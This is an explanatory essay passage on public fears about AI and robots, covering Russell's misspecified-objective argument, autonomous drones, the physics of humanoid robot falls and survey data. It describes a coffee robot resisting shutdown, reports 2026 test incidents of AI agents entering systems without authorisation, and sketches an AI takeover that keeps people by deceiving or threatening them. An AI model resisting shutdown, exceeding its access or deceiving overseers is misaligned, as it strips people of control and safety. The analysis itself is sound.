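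The article takes Bostrom to believe that intelligent machines will be hostile, and it ridicules his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But that machine destroys things because it needs material and nobody told it to stop, not because it is hostile. The article compares the example to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a 1797 poem in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The broom isn't hostile either, so the comparison supports Bostrom more than his critic.

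A better argument for the sceptics comes from the Royal Society, which warns that implausible humanoids may distract people from current problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. It adds that governments could waste effort on rules for machines that never arrive, or regulate useful ones too heavily. These risks are real, but fear can also have benefits. Some participants in the Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear power had helped to make safety part of the industry's culture.

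### Harm without malice

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the films mislead people about why a machine might be dangerous. He explains in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine can be dangerous if it is good at pursuing an objective that leaves out something people care about, even if it is not conscious and hates no one.

For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of power between a factory's machinery and its ventilation, and its score counts only the goods produced:

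score = power to machinery

power to machinery + power to ventilation = 100

The program gets the best score by giving all 100 units to the machinery and none to the ventilation. This would suffocate the workers without any intent to harm them, because the program's objective doesn't include airflow. More generally, Russell argues that a system optimising some things will often push others to an extreme if its objective ignores them.

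The same reasoning can make a machine look as if it wants to survive. In Russell's best-known example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off. HAL reasons in much the same way about its mission.

Engineers would usually notice the bad air and correct the program, which is why most badly chosen objectives cause inconvenience rather than disaster. The danger grows if the system acts faster than people can check it, hides what it is doing or can prevent them from changing it. Today's language models are less literal than the coffee robot because they can often work out what a person meant, but understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee that training has made the model act on it.

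Russell's argument does not require a machine to have a body. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software agents had entered real organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents are good evidence that a program can do unwanted things in the world without a body. They are much weaker evidence for the catastrophes that worry Russell, which would involve far more harm and a system that people could not bring back under control.

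### Drones that kill on human orders

An explosive drone has to fly, find a target and hit it. It doesn't have to pick anything up, and it usually destroys itself, so it avoids most of the problems that make household robots hard to build. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed decades ago, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. More recently, drones in Ukraine have used software to keep following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal.

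In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used weapons, including a Turkish drone called the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not establish that any drone had killed someone while working in this way. Outsiders often struggle to determine this, because the same drone may be able to fly with or without human control, and the wreckage may not show which mode it was in.

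These weapons are a counterexample to the sceptics' argument. A drone can kill even though it has no humanlike mind and its body is useless for almost everything else. Even an eagle would be a threat if somebody trained it to find people and attached a grenade to it.

They don't fit Russell's argument about wrong goals very well either. A drone that kills the person its owner meant to kill has done what its owner wanted, and the wish to kill belongs to a human being. Bad objectives and poor recognition do matter when a drone mistakes a civilian's car for a military vehicle, though the harm may then come from the machine's incompetence.

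Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a separate reason, which is that the number of people willing to take part would no longer limit the killing. An army with 100 pilots can attack with about 100 drones at a time if each drone needs a pilot, but it could launch thousands if the drones can find targets themselves. Supporters reply that the weapons might hit the right target more reliably than a frightened soldier. Which side is right depends partly on how well the software recognises targets in real battles, and armies have little reason to publish that.

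In the 2019 survey, 42% of British respondents expected smarter weapons and 30% expected computers more powerful than us, but fewer were concerned about the weapons than about the computers. They may have trusted their own side to use the weapons, since the question described AI as strengthening "our military power".

### Robots that fall on people

A humanoid robot can hurt someone by falling on them, even if it has no weapon, no wrong goal and no order to attack. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size robot while it is walking. A robot 1.8 metres tall would reach a little over two metres if it toppled with an arm outstretched, so three metres leaves some room for it to stumble before it falls.

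The danger comes partly from how these robots balance. People walk with springy legs and store energy in their tendons between steps. Current humanoids are much stiffer and rely on powerful motors to correct their balance. When a correction works, the robot's legs push against the ground and get rid of the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. But if the robot falls, the motors may already have set its legs moving fast, and a metal leg can strike anyone nearby.

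Small humanoids can seem harmless, but Brooks warns that making them bigger changes the danger a great deal. If every length grows by a factor s, the volume and therefore the mass grow by s³:

1.5 times the size: 1.5³ = 3.375 times the mass

Twice the size: 2³ = 8 times the mass

He concludes that a robot twice as big needs at least eight times as much energy to correct its balance. Its legs would have to be proportionally thicker, because a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s².

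The calculation is right about mass but understates the energy of a fall. Brooks bases it on the formula F = ma, which gives the force needed for the same acceleration. Energy also depends on distance, and the centre of a robot twice as tall has twice as far to fall. The energy of a fall therefore grows by s⁴, or 16 times when the height doubles. Suppose a robot 0.9 metres tall weighs 20 kilograms and its centre of mass is halfway up:

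Small robot: 20 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.45 m = 88 joules

Exact copy at twice the size: 160 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m = 1,411 joules

Engineers would not build an exact copy, though. With lighter materials and thinner parts, a robot 1.8 metres tall might weigh 70 kilograms instead of 160. Its fall would then release about 617 joules, seven times as much as the small robot's. Brooks's figure of eight is therefore a reasonable rough guide, although the reasoning behind it is incomplete. These figures exclude the energy that the motors add.

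Brooks argues from physics and experience, including a time when he was too close to a humanoid called Digit as it fell. He gives no injury rate, so the risk is hard to compare with that of a car or a ladder. The risk per hour will depend on how often the robots fall and how many people are near them. A company can put a factory robot behind a barrier, but a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to be close to that person.

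A reader who evidently works for Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, replied that newer robots use their motors to imitate springs. The reader called two years, or late 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial workplace. Brooks answered that he doubted it would happen that soon. He expects regulators to require walking robots to stay away from people until somebody designs a much safer one, and points out that even wheeled robots have difficulty getting approval.

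### The fears that depend on dexterity

The motor gap makes some fears less urgent, but only those about machines that would need skilled hands or reliable legs.

| Fear | Need for physical skill | Effect of the motor gap |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid soldiers search buildings and hold territory | High | Makes this unlikely for now |
| An AI system takes control and no longer needs people | High, to run and repair power stations, mines and factories | Keeps the system dependent on people |
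| Drones kill the people they are sent to kill | Low | Almost none |
| Software enters computer systems without permission | None | None |
| Large robots fall on people | None | Makes this worse where poor balance causes the fall |

A humanoid soldier would have to climb over rubble, open damaged doors, reload a weapon and get up after a fall, often without a network connection. Robots that struggle to hammer a nail are a long way from doing all of this reliably. An army could still put a gun on wheels or tracks, so robots' poor motor skill protects people more from the kind of robots seen in films than from armed robots in general.

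The second row describes a more serious limit. Computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and people do much of the manual work that supplies them. An AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply unless robots could do that work. This gives a system that plans ahead a reason to keep people alive, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. It could pay people to work for it, deceive them or threaten them. A system with a badly chosen objective might also cause a disaster without having planned for its own survival. This need for people will protect them less as robots improve.

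Most of the harms Americans say they fear from technology don't require machines with motor skill. In another YouGov survey, 41% were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. Of these fears, only the one about jobs has much to do with robots, and mainly for manual work.
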